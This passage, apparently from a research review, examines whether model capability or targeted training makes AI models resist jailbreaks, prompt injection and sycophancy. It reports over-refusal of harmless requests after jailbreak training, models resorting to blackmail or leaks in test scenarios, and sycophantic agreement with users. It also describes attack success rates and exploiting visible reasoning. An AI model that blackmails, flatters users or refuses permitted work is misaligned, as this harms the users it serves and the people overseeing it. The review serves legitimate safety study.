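Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Safety, or Just Capability?* on newer tests, several of them designed for agents. They measured capability with GPQA and with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They first tested about 20 models and later added more.

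| Outcome | Correlation with capability, first group | After adding models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing multi-step retail tasks | .60 (20 models) | Not retested |
| Resisting jailbreaks | .08 (21 models) | .34 (41 models) |
| Not resorting to blackmail or leaks in invented scenarios | −.44 (21 models) | −.16 (40 models) |

The .34 estimate for jailbreaks has a 95% interval from .03 to .60, so capability may help somewhat, but capability predicts success at ordinary tasks better. The differences between the two groups could be due to chance.

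On a test of prompt injection, a model's developer mattered more than its capability. Three Llama models from Meta resisted only 31% to 35% of the attacks, although their GPQA scores ranged from 30 to 50. Six OpenAI models, with GPQA scores from 40 to 77, resisted 87% to 94%. By a rough calculation from the published scores, the rank correlation between GPQA and resistance across all 18 models is about .29, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few models. The jailbreak results were similar. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining differences in resistance. Developers differ in many ways, but their safety training is an obvious possible explanation.

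The way a test is scored can also create or hide a link with capability. One of the tests asks models to read records of an agent's work and say whether the agent did anything unsafe. Its headline score correlated .76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that models correctly passed correlated only .16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of

2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*) = (2 × .527) ÷ 1.527 = .690

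where *p* is the share of records that really are unsafe. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that. Another test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which flatters weak models. Llama-3.1-8B came out as the safest of 18 models on it, at .89, while resisting only 32% of prompt injections.

Comparisons of only a few models warrant particular caution. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −.64 between two of their safety tests across seven models, which suggested a strong trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was .02. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative.

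### When the user is wrong

Avena and colleagues tested resistance to misleading suggestions by adding a wrong answer to their probability problems and presenting it as the user's opinion. The models' accuracy fell by 11% relative to its usual level when the wrong answer appeared alone. It fell by 7% when the answer came with a flawed argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when the argument was a real mistake by another model.

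Every model became less accurate when given the borrowed arguments, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. The drop was only weakly related to a model's usual accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the problems but very vulnerable to the arguments, while Gemini 3 Flash was the least vulnerable. This comparison is a little unfair to strong models because Avena and colleagues measured the drop in percentage points, and a model that usually gets 84% right can lose more points than one that gets 40%.

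The models seem to have been misled mainly by plausible reasoning, which isn't quite the same fault as sycophancy. If they had simply been agreeing with the user, the source of the argument should hardly have mattered. Their susceptibility to plausible reasoning also complicates the hope that capability will bring robustness, since attackers can use more capable models to write more plausible errors.

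Models also sometimes simply agree with the user. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, gave six models 160 prompts that stated a personal belief, on subjects from abortion to gravity. The models' answers shifted towards the prompt's framing, even on matters of fact. Some prompts told the model to look for evidence supporting or challenging the belief, so part of the shift may come from the models following instructions.

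### Training the same model to resist

Training experiments avoid many of the problems with comparing different models, because researchers can test the same model before and after training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) relied on the fact that a model often answers well when the prompt isn't manipulative. They collected a model's answers to plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the prompt included a misleading opinion or a jailbreak. The training answers came from the model itself, so it wasn't learning from a more capable one.

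With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this training cut the jailbreak success rate from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of requests and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. It reduced sycophancy much less, raising the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 86.0% to 89.2%.

The sycophancy training slightly reduced general knowledge, with the MMLU score falling from 90.3% to 89.1%. The jailbreak training more clearly made the model worse at answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% in one set and from 89.5% to 77.9% in another. These requests are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would probably notice less of a change, and some milder versions of the training had a smaller effect. But a model can always resist more attacks by refusing more requests, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without also knowing how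 often the model refuses harmless requests.

The sycophancy gains carried over to exam questions from outside the training set, though the misleading cue was much the same as in training. It is less clear whether the jailbreak gains carried over to new kinds of jailbreak, because the tests mixed these with kinds the model had trained on.

Training aimed at a fault can also make it worse. Irpan and colleagues tried an alternative method that trained models to prefer the answer they gave without pressure to the one they gave under it. It worked very well on the smallest model but lowered Gemini's rate of avoiding the user's wrong answer from 86.0% to 73.0%. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training reduced some deliberately planted faults but strengthened others, especially sycophancy. Consistency training reinforces whatever a model already does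 consistently. Irpan and colleagues had kept only jailbreak examples in which the model refused the same request without the jailbreak, and they warn that without such a filter the training could make a model consistently unsafe.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against a wider range of failures. The ten failures included sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single processor, and the agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

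Chen and colleagues report how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

For deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap between how often the model originally behaved well and 100%. Going from 60% to 80%, for example, would close half the gap. For sycophancy, the full system closed only about 23% to 29% of the gap in the runs that Chen and colleagues used to test its parts. For each failure, they chose a model with a lot of room to improve, so a typical model might gain less.

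For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For prompt injection, the agents worked with text tasks, while the unseen benchmark used an agent with tools. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't generalise. Training on varied examples seems to matter for models much as it did for the students who practised one rule in many cases.

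All of this transfer occurred within a single type of failure, so the results don't show that training a model against sycophancy makes it harder to manipulate in other ways. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can worsen another.

Capability fell more than the summary "largely preserving" suggests. Scores on MMLU held steady or rose for eight of the ten failures, and scores on school maths did so for seven. But the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. The capability check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The decline in instruction following might explain some of the gains in resistance, since a model that follows instructions less reliably will also follow fewer of an attacker's instructions.

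### Giving models longer to think

The experiments on thinking time are the strongest evidence that robustness can improve without special training. In many of the tests that Zaremba and colleagues ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, the attacks almost stopped working as thinking time grew, though there were important exceptions.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more inference-time compute can make smaller open models more robust too. But when attackers had access to the model's reasoning, thinking for longer consistently made models less robust. Developers can hide the reasoning, but Wu and Xiang note that attackers may be able to extract it, and that models using tools can remain vulnerable even when it is hidden.

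*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) may explain why thinking time helped so much in Zaremba's tests and so little in the public competition. It reports that extra thinking adds more robustness to models that are already robust. It proposes that this happens because a model can apply its safety rules to a manipulated input only if the input's parts resemble something in its training. Training on attacks makes more inputs familiar, and thinking then helps the model apply the rules to them. So thinking time may help mainly models with the right training, much as instructions to reason logically helped only more able people.

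If capability and specific training work together like this, no fixed share of robustness comes from either one, just as no fixed share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

### What the developers report

Recent models are much harder to manipulate than those in the 2025 competition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks and prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in jailbreak tests that asked for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. But Astra was also the most capable model the company had widely released, and OpenAI doesn't report how an equally capable model would do without the new training.

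Anthropic's models allow a slightly better comparison. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan that measures how often attackers succeed within 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model resisted slightly more attacks than Fable 5 despite not being more capable overall. General capability therefore can't explain its lead, but the lead is small and may be due to chance. Even Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored 0.2 points apart, and Anthropic applies its agent-safety results for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 as well.

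The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 is larger, but it doesn't hold across all tests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its vulnerability to attacks on agents, despite its record on the Gray Swan test. Anthropic also reports that its successor, Mythos 5.1, responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. If capability automatically brought robustness, there should be fewer results like these.

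Robustness also depends heavily on the environment a model works in. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed, so some of the scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that few attacks succeeded through the chat and more succeeded through tools and outside content.

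Extra safeguards around Opus 4.6 lowered the 78.6% to 57.1% without changing the model. A better result in a system card can therefore come from a more capable model, more robustness training, or added filters and instructions. The tests may also become easier. OpenAI checks each new model against jailbreaks that its testers found earlier, but success on those is weaker evidence of resistance to attacks nobody has tried yet.

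### Separating capability from training

In an invented example, a developer releases three models with capability scores of 100, 110 and 120. The first has had one round of robustness training, the second two and the third three. Attacks on them succeed 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, respectively. Either ten points of capability or one round of training could be lowering the success rate by ten percentage points. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more models following the same pattern wouldn't help to decide between them.

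To separate the effects of capability and specific training, a developer would have to vary them independently. It could train a small and a large model on the same data, copy each model, then give robustness training to some of the copies and an equal amount of ordinary training to the rest. Attackers who hadn't seen the training examples would then try to manipulate every copy, adapting their methods as they went. If capability is enough, the large model should resist manipulation better even without robustness training. If robustness training is necessary, size should make little difference among the copies that didn't get it. If the two work together, the training should help the large model more.

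Irpan and colleagues' results include a rough version of this comparison, because they gave consistency training to a small and a large model from each of two generations of Google's Gemma family. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Avoids user's wrong answer, before | After | Jailbreaks that succeed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 2.1% |
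| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 11.0% |

Resistance to jailbreaks came almost entirely from the specific training. Before that training, the larger model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one in the Gemma 2 family but harder in Gemma 3. After it, even the least resistant of the four models resisted far more jailbreaks than any of them had before.

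Capability does seem to help against sycophancy, perhaps because a suggestion is less likely to change an answer that a model reliably gets right. In Gemma 2, the larger model's advantage before training was 21.5 points, more than training added to either model. In Gemma 3, the advantage was only 5.7 points, and training added about twice that. Part of the larger models' advantage is just knowledge. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of the exam questions wrong with no suggestion, so if its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one about 13% of the time anyway. Allowing for this in both Gemma 2 models reduces the advantage to about 16 points, which is still substantial.

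There were only four of these models, and all were far weaker than current ones. They had also already been through their developer's ordinary training, which may have differed between sizes. Chen and colleagues used a model closer to current ones, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for it over about 60 hours. After training on around 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

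Both versions come from the same underlying model, so the result shows how much a small amount of targeted training can improve a capable model. It may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and Chen and colleagues picked the best one using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. They also trained only one underlying model. Repeating the experiment on early versions of a weaker and a stronger model, with the same examples, would show whether capability adds anything to the effect of the training.
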